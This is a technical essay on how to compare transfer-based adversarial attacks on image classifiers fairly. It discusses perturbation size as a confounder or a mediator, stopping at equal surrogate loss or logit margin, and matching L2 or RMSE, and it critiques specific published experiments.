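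Success rate also depends on how much the victim's loss must rise before it misclassifies an image. At size 10, A succeeds and B fails if the required rise is 0.9, both succeed if it is 0.5, and both fail if it is 3. Two attacks with quite different alignments can therefore score the same on a victim that is very easy or very hard to fool.

### Confounder or mediator

Whether perturbation size should be held equal depends on why the sizes differ, which means the question couldn't be settled by even a perfect formula. A confounder is a variable that affects the outcome and differs between the compared groups for reasons unrelated to what is being tested. If coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, smoking confounds a comparison of the two groups' health. A mediator is a variable through which what is being tested affects the outcome. Exercise lowers blood pressure partly by reducing weight,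 so a comparison restricted to people of equal weight would miss that part of the benefit.

Perturbation size can be a confounder or part of how an attack works. If a researcher gives only one attack a random start, or gives the new method a longer step than the baseline, the difference in size comes from the settings. Size is then a confounder, and the comparison should hold it equal. Momentum, however, enlarges the perturbation even when the settings are unchanged, so the extra size is part of how momentum works. Equalising size then answers the narrower question of how much of the improvement would remain without the extra size.

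Suppose a plain attack has a victim alignment of 0.05 and a size of 8, its momentum version has an alignment of 0.06 and a size of 12, and the victim's gradient norm is 1. The plain attack raises the victim's loss by 0.40 and the momentum version by 0.72, a lead of 0.32. If both have size 8, the lead shrinks to 0.08, and if both have size 12, it is 0.12. The share of the lead due to direction therefore depends on the size at which the researcher matches the attacks. But momentum also multiplies the rise by 1.8, which is 1.5 from size times 1.2 from direction, and in the linear approximation those factors are the same whichever size is used for matching.

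The early version of Chen and colleagues' paper treats perturbation size as a mediator, though it doesn't use that word. It calls RMSE an "intermediate variable" and argues that if optimisers affect transfer through RMSE, fixing the RMSE should make their success rates equal. The paper also asks researchers to equalise RMSE for fairness and regards enlarging perturbations as a trick. This is a separate claim, because showing experimentally that a method works through size doesn't show that doing so is cheating.

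Controlling a mediator may also mean changing the method. Wang, Ren and colleagues considered it unfair to compare perturbations of different magnitudes, so before comparing MI with an ordinary iterative attack, they replaced MI's running sum of gradients with a running average, which stops the steps from growing. This suits their study of how the parts of a perturbation work together. But the result of this comparison applies to the averaged attack, and standard MI may behave differently.

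Some methods are designed to make the perturbation larger inside the network. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues start from a finished adversarial example and let the perturbation's direction change somewhat in exchange for a larger norm. They do this at an intermediate layer because a larger norm in the image itself would be more visible. With ResNet18 as the surrogate on small images, this lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 45.1% under MI to 37.7%. A researcher could equalise the L2 norm of the image change without disabling this mechanism, but equalising the norm at the intermediate layer would remove most of the effect the method is designed to produce.

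### An attacker's question and a researcher's

An attacker who faces only a limit on each pixel value has no reason to use less than the full limit. If the limit caps size at 16 in the example, A can raise the victim's loss by 1.6 and B by 1.28, so scoring A at size 10 would understate what it can do. The extra size also helps in practice. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found a correlation above 0.8 between misclassification and L2 norm. For a defender who wants to know the worst that can happen under ε, an attack's success still counts when it comes from size.

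The opposing argument is that researchers bound perturbations so that people won't notice them, and Chen and colleagues point out that a larger L2 norm makes a perturbation easier to see under the same ε. If the bound stands in for visibility, the success rate doesn't account for how much easier larger perturbations are to see.

A researcher asking whether a method finds more general directions has a stronger reason to remove the effect of perturbation size, because a larger perturbation can make up for a worse direction. The researcher also needs to state which victim models "general" covers. Wang and colleagues found in their 2026 benchmark that methods that do well on ordinarily trained models don't always do well on defended ones, so a method may have the better direction for one group and the worse direction for the other.

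Holding perturbation size equal isn't always practical. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that perturbations from different attacks can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so no single threshold suits them all. Comparing only similar attacks avoids the problem but excludes many methods a researcher might want to test.

Perturbations of equal size can also differ in visibility, since a few large changes and many small ones can have the same L2 norm. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) rates an attack as stronger if it causes more errors while keeping SSIM higher. This criterion can rank two attacks only when one is better on both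 measures. Curl and colleagues report SSIM, PSNR and L2 norm next to the success rate, but under a single L∞ bound. Readers can see that two attacks differ in visibility, but not what their success rates would be at equal visibility.

Computation also needs to be controlled. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues holds the number of steps equal, but SI computes five gradients per step while MI computes one. Huang and colleagues were more careful, comparing 20 steps of the baseline with 10 steps of the baseline followed by 10 steps of their own method.

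For attacks on the same images, surrogate and victims, the last column of the table gives the quantity that determines their ranking in the linear picture.

| Question | What to hold equal | What decides the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| How much damage is possible under ε? | ε, with each attack free to use the whole allowance | Size × victim alignment |
| Which method finds the better direction? | L2 norm or RMSE, as well as ε | Victim alignment |
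| Which attack overfits the surrogate less? | Surrogate loss, with sizes reported | Victim alignment ÷ surrogate alignment |
| Which attack does more damage at equal visibility? | SSIM or another perceptual score, or ratings by people | Size possible at that score × victim alignment |
| Which attack does more damage for equal compute? | Number of gradient computations, as well as ε | Size × victim alignment reached within the budget |

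## Stopping every attack at the same surrogate loss

A comparison at equal surrogate loss shows which attack overfits the surrogate less, but only if the settings don't otherwise favour one attack. Chen and colleagues ran two such comparisons, and in both, larger perturbations transferred better. They took this as evidence that perturbation size explains much of the difference between attacks, but their settings leave room for other explanations.

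### Seven optimisers, one stopping rule

The experiments compare seven optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into steps. They are plain gradient descent, momentum, Nesterov momentum, M-SVAG and three members of the Adam family. M-SVAG follows a running average of the gradient but takes shorter steps for pixel values whose recent gradients have been inconsistent.

For each optimiser and each of four surrogates, the procedure was:

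1. Take one of 1,000 ImageNet images and compute the optimiser's first direction, d₁, on the surrogate.
2. Choose a step size for that image so that the first step has a preset RMSE.
3. Take steps, keeping every pixel value within 16 of its original value.
4. Stop when the surrogate loss reaches 0.03, or after ten steps.
5. Test the result on nine victims.

If r is the preset RMSE and N is the number of pixel values, the step size for the image is

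$$\alpha = \frac{r\sqrt{N}}{\|d_1\|_2}$$

The rule adjusts for gradients of different lengths, but Chen and colleagues didn't use the same r for every optimiser.

| Optimiser | RMSE of the first step | Rank by success on victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adam family | 1 | 1–3 |
| M-SVAG | 0.01 | 4 |
| Gradient descent | 0.3 | 5 |
| Nesterov and ordinary momentum | 0.01 | 6–7 |

The ranking by RMSE was nearly the same as the ranking by success. Momentum came last when the attacks didn't use signed steps and all stopped at the same surrogate loss. It transfers much better than plain I-FGSM under the usual protocol, where signed steps let it build up a much larger perturbation.

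Whatever caused the ranking, surrogate loss alone doesn't determine transfer, because attacks stopped at the same loss succeeded at different rates. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same authors, supports this conclusion with a weaker control. It compares attacks with different objectives and finds that they transfer differently even when all of them fool the surrogate on nearly every image.

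### What a loss of 0.03 means

Chen and colleagues don't state which label the loss of 0.03 refers to. There are at least three possibilities.

| What the loss measures | What 0.03 implies on the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the correct label | Correct label has a probability of 97% |
| Cross-entropy of a wrong label, which the attack lowers | Wrong label has a probability of 97% |
| Cross-entropy of the correct label, divided by the 1,000 classes | Correct label has a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion |

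The first reading can't be right for an attack that raises the loss. An image that the surrogate classifies correctly with 90% confidence starts at a loss of 0.105, so the attack would stop before taking a step.

Some circumstantial evidence favours the division by 1,000. The 2020 paper on attention multiplies cross-entropy by 1,000 to balance it against another term, which would make sense if the software averaged the loss over classes.

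The tiny first steps also fit this reading, because the gradients probably grew a great deal during the attack. If the gradient had stayed the same throughout an attack with momentum, and momentum had kept every past gradient in full, the ten steps would have had RMSEs of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, for a total of only 0.55. Such a small change is unlikely to have fooled the victims more than half the time, as momentum perturbations from this experiment did with VGG16 as the surrogate. Cross-entropy gradients for the correct label grow as the attack drives its probability down, whereas those for a chosen wrong label shrink as that label approaches 97%. The argument isn't conclusive, because the network's logits may also become more sensitive to the pixels as the image changes.

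The two plausible readings of the threshold describe attacks of very different strength. If a wrong label has 97% of the probability, its logit is at least 3.5 above every other, whereas if the correct label's cross-entropy is 30, the largest wrong logit is at least 23 above the correct one. Anyone who reuses the threshold should take the definition of the loss from the paper's FairAttack code.

### Does size explain the ranking?

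The optimisers' first steps differ in RMSE by a factor of 100. If the gradient stayed constant, ten steps of gradient descent would produce an RMSE of 3. Over the same ten steps, Adam, with its usual settings and without the correction for early steps, would move about 17 times the length of its first step and reach the bound of 16. The choice of step sizes may therefore explain some of the difference in perturbation size between optimisers.

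Unequal first steps are defensible because momentum accumulates gradients and Adam rescales them, so the same first step leads to very different later ones. Chen and colleagues presumably chose values that worked for each optimiser. The final ranking also doesn't simply follow the size of the first steps, since M-SVAG's was 30 times smaller than gradient descent's and its attacks still transferred better.

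Large steps also make the stopping rule less exact. An optimiser that changes every pixel value by 1 or more at each step can overshoot the threshold by a wide margin, while one that takes small steps stops just past it. The ten-step limit has the opposite effect, leaving some images below the threshold. If Adam overshot more often and momentum ran out of steps more often, their surrogate losses would differ in the same direction as their success rates. A table of final losses, with the share of images that reached 0.03, would show how much these errors affected the ranking.

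The optimisers also provide fewer independent comparisons than their number suggests. Three belong to one family, and Nesterov momentum is a small modification of ordinary momentum, which leaves about four distinct kinds. Four items would match a given order by chance one time in 24. Repeating the comparison on four surrogates adds some evidence, but any bias from the step sizes would recur on each surrogate.

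The experiment with a reward for distance deals with part of this problem, because it compares each optimiser with a modified version of itself. Chen and colleagues added the distance from the original image to the attack's objective:

$$\max_{\delta}\; A(x+\delta) + 0.004\,D(x+\delta,\,x)$$

Here A is the attack's usual objective on the surrogate and D is the distance. The attack stopped at the same surrogate loss as before. RMSE and the success rate on the victim models both rose throughout.

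This is better evidence than the ranking of optimisers, but the reward changes the perturbation's direction as well as its size. If D is the L2 norm, its gradient is δ/‖δ‖₂, and the gradient of the RMSE points the same way. The reward therefore pushes each pixel value further in the direction it has already moved, in proportion to how far it has moved. Suppose two pixel values have changed by 4 and 1, and the surrogate's gradient alone would now move both equally. With the reward, the next step moves the first value more. Over a whole attack, this gives early gradients more influence on the final direction and later gradients less.

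That may help transfer for a reason unrelated to size. Later gradients come from an image already fitted to the surrogate, so they may contain more of the surrogate's peculiarities. The reward could also delay the stopping point, since part of each step increases distance instead of surrogate loss, and the attack would then use more gradients.

Enlarging the perturbations alone had no such benefit. Chen and colleagues enlarged momentum's perturbations from the fixed-loss comparison, and transfer hardly changed. If the perturbations' small size were the main reason for momentum's low rank, enlarging them should have improved transfer.

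Together, the experiments suggest that an optimiser can use extra distance to find perturbations that transfer better at the same surrogate loss, but they don't show that distance itself causes the improvement. The perturbation's direction could even get worse. For example, if the reward increased the perturbation's size by 20% and the rise in the victim's loss by 10%, alignment with the victim would have fallen by about 8% in the linear approximation.

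A cleaner experiment would vary the step size of a single optimiser. Gradient descent with first steps of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, stopped at exactly the same loss, would produce perturbations of different sizes from one update rule. Larger steps would follow the curve of the loss less closely, so the direction would change somewhat, but the hundredfold difference between methods would disappear. Chen and colleagues' other approach, which fixes RMSE instead of loss, removes the size difference directly.

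### Cross-entropy or logit margin

A fixed-loss comparison needs a measure of how thoroughly the attack has fooled the surrogate. Cross-entropy is the obvious choice because most attacks already compute it, but the logit margin has a clearer meaning:

$$m = \max_{k\ne y} z_k - z_y$$

In this formula, z_y is the logit of the correct label, and the maximum is over all wrong labels. The margin is negative when the surrogate classifies the input correctly, zero at the decision boundary, and positive when the surrogate misclassifies it.

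With two classes, cross-entropy is a function of the margin m. It is ln(1 + e^m) for an attack that raises the correct label's loss and ln(1 + e^(−m)) for one that lowers the wrong label's loss.

| Margin | Loss of the correct label | Loss of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 5.0067 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 10.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 15 | 15.0000003 | 0.0000003 |

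Each loss is nearly flat on one side of the boundary and nearly a straight line on the other. Targeted attacks end on the flat part, where the softmax saturates. Raising the margin from 5 to 15 makes the wrong label far more secure but lowers its loss by less than 0.007, so two attacks with almost the same loss can differ greatly in strength.

Computer arithmetic makes this worse. In the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, a probability within about 0.00000006 of 1 can round to exactly 1. This happens at a margin of around 17, and the loss and its gradient then become zero. An untargeted attack can meet a similar limit if the software replaces probabilities below one in ten million with that value before taking the logarithm, which caps the loss at 16.1. Computing cross-entropy directly from the logits avoids this cap.

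With more than two classes, equal cross-entropy doesn't even guarantee the same answer. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 1%, which gives a loss of 4.6:

| Where the other 99% goes | Margin | Surrogate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong label | 4.6 | Wrong |
| 99 wrong labels, equally | 0 | Tie |
| 999 wrong labels, equally | −2.3 | Correct |

With 1,000 classes, only a loss above 6.9 guarantees that the surrogate is wrong, and only a loss below 0.69 guarantees that it is right. The margin distinguishes wrong predictions from right ones because it compares the correct label with the highest-scoring other label.

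*Transfer Attacks Revisited* gives some evidence that untargeted transfer improves with a larger gap between the adversarial class's logit and that of the next most likely class. Carlini and Wagner's attacks have a setting, κ, for a similar gap. Once the gap reaches κ, their objective no longer rewards increasing it.

The margin depends on only one wrong label, which can be a disadvantage. The victim's highest-scoring wrong label may differ from the surrogate's, and an attack that lowers the correct logit relative to those of many wrong labels may transfer better than one that raises the logit of a single wrong label. Stopping at a fixed margin and also reporting cross-entropy is sensible for an untargeted comparison. For a targeted comparison, the margin should be the target's logit minus the largest other logit.

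### A usable procedure

The stopping test should use the same loss for every attack, computed on the untransformed image, though each attack should still use its own objective to choose each step. DI and SI compute their gradients on transformed copies of the image. The losses on those copies can be lower than the loss on the image itself, because the transformations may weaken the perturbation. If each attack stopped according to its own loss, DI and SI could therefore continue well past the point where MI stopped.

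This also works for attacks with different objectives. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on attention, meaning the parts of the image that influence the network's decision. Values of that loss can't be converted to cross-entropy values, but the surrogate's logits are available with either loss.

Every attack must be able to reach the stopping level. A researcher can find such a level by running each attack for its full number of steps on a separate set of images and recording the highest margin on each image. If 95% of images reach a margin of at least 12 under the weakest attack and at least 31 under the strongest, then 12 is about the highest level that is fair to both. The researcher should choose the level without using victim results, since they could otherwise pick the one at which a favoured attack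 looks best.

A very low level isn't useful either. According to *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm*, attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate transfer weakly. Attacks stopped near the surrogate's decision boundary may all fail on the victim, and comparing their success rates is then little help in deciding which is better. Testing several levels, such as 4, 8 and 12, shows whether the ranking depends on the level.

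The following pseudocode applies the rule to one attack. Each attack in the comparison needs to use the same surrogate, images and level c.

```
for each image x, label y, that the surrogate classifies correctly:
    current = attack.start(x)
    reached = false

    for t = 1 to T:
        proposed = attack.step(current)      # the attack's own objective

        if margin(surrogate, proposed, y) >= c:
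            low = 0
            high = 1
            repeat 10 times:
                mid = (low + high) / 2
                trial = current + mid * (proposed - current)
                if margin(surrogate, trial, y) >= c:
                    high = mid
                else:
                    low = mid
            current = current + high * (proposed - current)
            reached = true
            exit the inner loop

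        current = proposed

    save current, reached, t, final margin and L2 norm

success rate = saved images that fool the victim / all saved images
```

The inner search prevents overshoot. If the margin is 9 before a step and 13 after it, some point on the line between the two images has a margin of 10, because the logits change continuously. The search halves the interval ten times, which locates a crossing to within about a thousandth of the step. Every trial image stays within ε and the valid pixel range because both ends of the line do. The search runs the surrogate ten times per image and needs no gradients. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers afterwards can shift the margin slightly, so the saved margin should be measured on the rounded image.

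The same search also works for FGSM. It shortens the single step until the surrogate loss just reaches c, which is effectively FGSM with a different ε for each image. If the loss rises past c but falls back below it by the end of the full step, checking the loss at regular intervals along the step may still find a crossing.

The success rate must include images that never reach c. Suppose attack A reaches c on all 1,000 images and fools the victim on 500. Attack B reaches c on only 700, and fools the victim on 420 of those and 30 of the other 300. Excluding the images that never reach c would give B a success rate of 60% and A one of 50%. Including them lowers B's rate to 45%, below A's 50%.

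But the full count isn't strictly a comparison at equal loss, since 300 of B's images stopped before reaching c. Counting successes on only the 700 images that both attacks brought to c fixes this. If A fooled the victim on 430 of those 700, for example, it is also slightly ahead at equal loss. If the two counts disagree, c is probably too high.

### Why the level doesn't carry over to another surrogate

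The same margin can represent very different amounts of damage on two networks. Doubling all of a network's logits leaves its predictions unchanged but doubles every margin, so an attack that reaches a margin of 5 on the original network reaches 10 on the doubled one. Cross-entropy has the same problem, because past the boundary it rises by almost as much as the margin does.

Training affects this scale. Label smoothing, for instance, trains a network to give the correct label slightly less than full probability. With 1,000 classes and the common setting of 0.1, the target is about 90% for the correct label and 0.01% for each of the others, which corresponds to a gap of 9.1 between the correct label's logit and each of the others. Without smoothing, a larger gap always lowers the training loss.

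The surrogate's robustness matters even more. An adversarially trained surrogate resists small perturbations, so an attack has to change the image more to reach a given loss. The larger perturbation is more likely to fool an ordinary victim, so the robust network will look like the better surrogate even if its gradient directions are no better.

Chen and colleagues' results show that a common loss threshold does little to equalise surrogates. At the same threshold, the momentum attack succeeded more than twice as often with VGG16 as the surrogate as with InceptionV3. This gap does not measure overfitting, because a loss of 0.03 may correspond to quite different logits in the two networks. A study with several surrogates should rank the attacks separately on each one and check whether the rankings agree.

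### Choosing ε for equal damage

Some researchers adjust the perturbation limit, ε, so that every attack has the same effect on the attacked model. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) studies how the choice of norm affects a perturbation's form, varying p from 1 to 2 on nine networks and four image datasets. Because the same ε allows different perturbations under each norm, they chose a separate ε for every combination of norm, network and dataset, so that the attack cut the network's accuracy to one third of its original value. For example, a network that was right on 90% of images would be right on 30% under each attack.

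With damage held equal, they found that p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between sparse perturbations (most of the change in few pixels) and smooth ones. They tested each attack only on the network it was built for, so the results don't measure transfer. A researcher could still use the calibration method to study transfer, by adjusting ε for each attack until all of them cut the surrogate's accuracy by the same amount and then testing the adversarial examples on the victim models.

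This is easier than stopping each image separately, but it equalises less, because an image misclassified by a margin of 0.1 lowers accuracy as much as one misclassified by a margin of 20. A target of one third would also require a very small ε on an ordinary ImageNet network, since iterative attacks at ε = 16 fool the surrogate almost every time. Perturbations that small may not transfer at all.

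Even at the same surrogate loss, different algorithms can produce different perturbations. Duhme and colleagues had to use one algorithm at p = 1 and another at p = 1.01, although the two norms are almost the same. On most networks, the algorithm for p = 1 changed more pixels. They concluded that the optimiser, and not just the norm, affects how sparse a perturbation is.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, calibrated each source model in a similar way but measured a different effect. Their models take an image and predict activity in regions of the human visual system. Each combines a vision network with a linear formula fitted to brain scans. An attack changes the image to raise or lower the predicted activity.

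The first test used a fixed L2 limit of 5 and a single step. Perturbations from standard networks had little effect on other models, while those from adversarially trained networks transferred somewhat better. The second test raised the limit for each source model until the predicted brain activity changed by about 1.0, which does not mean a success rate of 100%. The adversarially trained networks needed much larger perturbations to reach that change, and these transferred reliably, especially to other adversarially trained networks.

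The larger size is an obvious explanation for the transfer, so McNeal and Ratan Murty also tested random noise of equal size. The noise had less effect, so they concluded that size couldn't entirely account for the transfer. But this test doesn't show that adversarially trained networks provide better directions than standard ones, because random noise doesn't follow any model's gradient. A closer control would be to enlarge perturbations from standard networks to the same size and test them on the other models.

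## Matching the size of the perturbations

Perturbation size is in one respect easier to match than surrogate loss, because it depends only on the original and changed images and is therefore comparable across surrogates. However, it is hard to bring an attack to a chosen size without changing how the attack works.

### Stopping at a set L2 norm

The simplest procedure runs each attack until its perturbation reaches a chosen length τ:

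$$\text{stop at the first step } t \text{ for which } \|\delta_t\|_2 \ge \tau$$

Wang, Ren and colleagues used this rule to study interactions, meaning how much more two parts of a perturbation achieve together than separately. To leading order, the interaction between pixel values a and b is δ_a H_ab δ_b, where H_ab is a second derivative of the attack's objective. Doubling a perturbation therefore quadruples its interactions, and it usually improves transfer as well. If size weren't controlled, stronger interactions would tend to accompany better transfer for this reason alone. After controlling for size, the researchers found that perturbations with weaker interactions transferred better.

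Their attack maximises the surrogate loss minus a penalty on size:

$$\max_\delta\; \ell(x+\delta) - c\,\|\delta\|_p^p$$

They varied c, with p = 2 in one setting and p = 5 in another. In the linear approximation, the size of each pixel's change is proportional to the magnitude of its gradient entry raised to the power 1/(p − 1). Gradient entries of 16 and 1 therefore produce changes in the ratio 16 to 1 when p = 2, but 2 to 1 when p = 5. So two perturbations with the same L2 norm can spread the change over the image very differently.

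The penalty also complicates the choice of τ. With p = 2 and a linear loss, the attack settles at a norm of ‖g‖₂/(2c), so doubling c halves the final size. An attack may therefore never reach τ if c is large, or pass it long before converging if c is small. In their appendix, Wang, Ren and colleagues report that they allowed 1,000 steps and set τ so that attacks with different values of c had almost converged when they reached it. This avoids comparing attacks at different stages of convergence, but it can only work over a limited range of c.

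Large steps can overshoot τ. The halving search from the fixed-loss procedure corrects this if it tests the L2 norm instead of the margin. The norm crosses τ exactly once along the last step, so the search can only converge to that crossing.

### Adjusting the formula instead of the stopping point

For their proofs, Wang, Ren and colleagues equalised size by changing the attacks' formulas. To compare an attack of m steps with a one-step attack, they gave the single step m times the length:

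$$\delta_{\text{multi}} = \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{m-1}\nabla\ell(x+\delta_t), \qquad \delta_{\text{single}} = \alpha m\,\nabla\ell(x)$$

The two sizes are equal if the gradient keeps the same length and direction throughout. If ten gradients have equal length but lie at right angles to each other, the ten-step perturbation is 3.2 times as long as one of its steps, while the "matched" single-step perturbation is 10 times as long. With cross-entropy, the single-step perturbation can instead be too small. If the first gradient is a hundredth as long as each of the next nine and all ten point the same way, the ten-step perturbation is 90 times as long as the single-step one.

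Wang, Ren and colleagues call the balance rough and justify it for losses computed from logits, whose gradients have a fairly stable length. When they checked the result on ImageNet images, they matched the two magnitudes directly.

They also rewrote the momentum attack:

$$g_t = \mu_t\,g_{t-1} + (1-\mu_t)\,\nabla\ell(x+\delta_{t-1}), \qquad \mu_t = \frac{t-1}{t}$$

This makes g_t the plain average of the first t gradients. Ignoring signs and normalisation, the three versions of the attack weight their gradients over ten steps as follows.

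| Attack | Total weight on gradients | Share of the first gradient | Share of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Standard momentum, μ = 1 | 55 | 18% | 2% |
| Rewritten momentum | 10 | 29% | 1% |

The rewritten attack has the same total weight as the attack without momentum, but it depends on the first gradient even more than standard momentum does, which makes it more like a one-step attack. Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that one-step attacks have weaker interactions than multi-step ones, so the weaker interactions they find for momentum may come partly from the rewriting. Equal total weight also doesn't guarantee perturbations of equal size, because gradients that point in different directions still cancel.

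### A common L2 bound

Another option is to replace the limit on the change in each pixel value with a limit on the L2 norm of the perturbation. An L∞ bound of ε is usually converted to an L2 bound of ε√N, the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes all N pixel values by ε. This L2 bound allows every perturbation that the L∞ bound allows, but also many others, since single pixel values may now change by far more than ε.

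Wang, Ren and colleagues report results for both bounds, which suggest how much looser the L2 bound is. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and ε = 16, PGD fooled seven victims 44% of the time on average under the L∞ bound and 72% under the L2 bound. Their own attack, which penalises interactions, scored 69% and 87%. Its lead over PGD shrank from 25 points to 16, as one would expect if part of the original lead came from perturbation size, but it could also have shrunk because a 72% baseline leaves less room for improvement.

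A shared bound makes perturbations equal in size only if every attack reaches it, so comparisons need to report the measured norms alongside the success rates. The conversion between bounds also needs checking. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) reports that its ScorePGD attack ranks first under both kinds of bound, but it uses 244 for √N. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √N is 388, so the L2 bound would allow an RMSE of about 10 instead of the intended 16.

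### Seven optimisers at RMSE 15

Chen and colleagues combined an L∞ bound with a target RMSE. They used the same seven optimisers, four surrogates and nine victims as in their fixed-loss experiment, kept ε at 16, and stopped each attack when its RMSE approached 15 or after ten steps. To reach that size, they made the first steps much larger than before:

| Optimiser | RMSE of first step, fixed-loss test | RMSE of first step, fixed-RMSE test |
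|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.3 | 8 |
| Ordinary and Nesterov momentum | 0.01 | 2 |
| Adam family | 1 | 4 |
| M-SVAG | 0.01 | 2 |

On each surrogate, almost all the optimisers now had nearly the same success rate. Chen and colleagues had predicted this, but the prediction was very unlikely to fail at an RMSE of 15.

The largest possible RMSE under this bound is 16, so each perturbation, with an RMSE of 15, already has (15/16)², or 88%, of the largest possible squared change. FGSM's RMSE of about 15.6 is close to the most an attack can reach in practice, and relative to that the share is 93%. At RMSE 15, at least 72% of pixel values must have changed by more than 12, and at most 16% can have changed by 8 or less.

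Such a perturbation is almost entirely determined by its signs. The cosine between any perturbation and its own signs has a lower limit:

$$\cos(\delta,\,\text{sign}\,\delta) = \frac{\sum_i|\delta_i|}{\sqrt{N}\,\|\delta\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\epsilon}$$

The inequality holds because no change exceeds ε, so |δ_i| is at least δ_i²/ε. At RMSE 15 the cosine is at least 0.94. At RMSE 7 the lower bound is only 0.44, so two attacks could still distribute their changes very differently.

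Much of the difference between these optimisers is in how they distribute the perturbation across pixel values. Gradient descent preserves the relative sizes of the gradient entries, while Adam evens them out. Clipping removes most of that difference when the perturbation is this large. In the earlier example of 100 pixel values, one has a gradient entry of 16 and the other 99 have an entry of 1. If an unsigned step is long enough to reach RMSE 15 under a bound of 16, the first value changes by 16 and each of the others by about 15. The changes are almost equal, so gradient descent has in effect taken a signed step.

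The optimisers could still have differed in their signs, which can matter a great deal. The early version of Chen and colleagues' paper gives results near the size limit for both FGSM and the LARA version of DI, TI and MI, which keeps taking steps until the RMSE starts to fall. The LARA success rates below are averages over the same nine victims.

| Surrogate | FGSM RMSE | FGSM success (%) | DI+TI+MI LARA RMSE | DI+TI+MI LARA success (%) |
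|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 15.57 | 58.1 | 14.64 | 57.6 |
| ResNet50 | 15.56 | 43.3 | 14.64 | 54.4 |
| InceptionV3 | 15.58 | 32.0 | 14.27 | 48.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.59 | 42.0 | 14.59 | 57.9 |

On three surrogates, the LARA attack's success rate is 11 to 16 points higher, although its perturbations are slightly smaller. The flat result for the seven optimisers therefore wasn't inevitable. It may arise because all seven compute gradients of the same loss on the untransformed image.

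### Smaller sizes

Chen and colleagues report the seven-optimiser test only at RMSE 15. Their other tables nevertheless contain attacks that happen to have similar, smaller sizes.

Two of these attacks use very different update rules. PGD takes signed steps without momentum, and the momentum attack from the fixed-loss experiment takes unsigned steps. On ResNet50, PGD succeeded on 34.6% of images at an RMSE of 6.39, and the momentum attack succeeded on 32.7% at 6.08. Their success rates on InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 are also within 2.5 points of each other, although the perturbation sizes differ more than on ResNet50. The largest gap in success rate is 5.2 points, on VGG16. These results give some support to Chen and colleagues' claim about optimisers at sizes well below RMSE 15, but they cover only two update rules, and the sizes were not deliberately matched.

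Attacks that change the gradient itself give a different result. The next table compares PGD with DI and TI to an attack that combines SI with the attention-based loss. The two perturbation sizes in each pair differ by at most 8%.

| Surrogate | DI+TI RMSE | DI+TI success (%) | SI+attention RMSE | SI+attention success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 8.46 | 43.1 | 8.65 | 69.0 |
| ResNet50 | 7.80 | 38.6 | 7.22 | 45.1 |
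| InceptionV3 | 6.79 | 31.9 | 6.82 | 30.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 7.50 | 39.9 | 7.21 | 46.1 |

On VGG16 the gap is 26 points, and on InceptionV3 the order reverses. The gap on VGG16 is still 21.7 points when the perturbations match more closely in size. At an RMSE of 12.1, PGD with DI, TI and MI succeeds on 51.0% of images, and the LARA version of SI with the attention loss succeeds on 72.7%.

Perturbation size may thus explain most of the difference between optimisers that follow the same gradient, but it doesn't explain the difference between attacks that compute different gradients, as most newer transfer attacks do. A stricter test would run the seven optimisers at an RMSE of 5 or 6, where they can differ more.

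### Enlarging finished perturbations

It would be convenient to equalise size after the attacks have finished, by multiplying each perturbation by a constant. The rescaling and stripe tests by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, show the risk. The full results, with RMSE and success rate before and after each change, are:

| Surrogate | Multiplied by 1.2: RMSE | Multiplied by 1.2: success (%) | Stripes: RMSE | Stripes: success (%) |
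|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.62 → 7.94 | 55.11 → 52.40 | 12.09 → 15.70 | 51.04 → 43.63 |
| ResNet50 | 6.08 → 7.31 | 32.70 → 32.49 | 11.82 → 15.69 | 49.57 → 43.80 |
| DenseNet121 | 5.62 → 6.73 | 33.77 → 34.10 | 12.10 → 15.69 | 50.23 → 45.07 |
| InceptionV3 | 4.80 → 5.77 | 23.54 → 25.88 | 11.68 → 15.69 | 42.90 → 39.66 |

The larger the perturbations were to begin with, the less multiplying them by 1.2 helped. The largest, from VGG16, lost 2.7 points, and the smallest, from InceptionV3, gained 2.3. This fits the earlier explanation by curvature, since a longer step in a fixed direction would help at first and later do harm. Four surrogates are too few to establish this, though, and VGG16 also had the highest success rate before the scaling.

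The drop on VGG16 also means that at least 2.7% of the image and victim pairs went from a wrong answer back to the correct one as the perturbation grew. An attack that reached 7.94 by taking more gradient steps could have corrected its direction along the way.

An RMSE of 12.09 on VGG16 before the stripes were added means that at least 35% of the pixel changes were below 15, the threshold for replacement. If the stripes were unrelated to the attack, they gave about half of those changes the wrong sign. The lower success rate therefore shows that making the perturbation larger can't make up for wrong signs, but it doesn't show that size itself is harmful.

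To get perturbations of equal size, researchers should rerun the attacks at that size or stop them when they reach it. They should rescale finished perturbations only after checking that this gives similar results. Rerunning an attack on a small sample of images is enough for this check. If the attack succeeds as often when stopped at RMSE 6 as when its perturbations are scaled down from 12 to 6, rescaling is probably safe for that attack.

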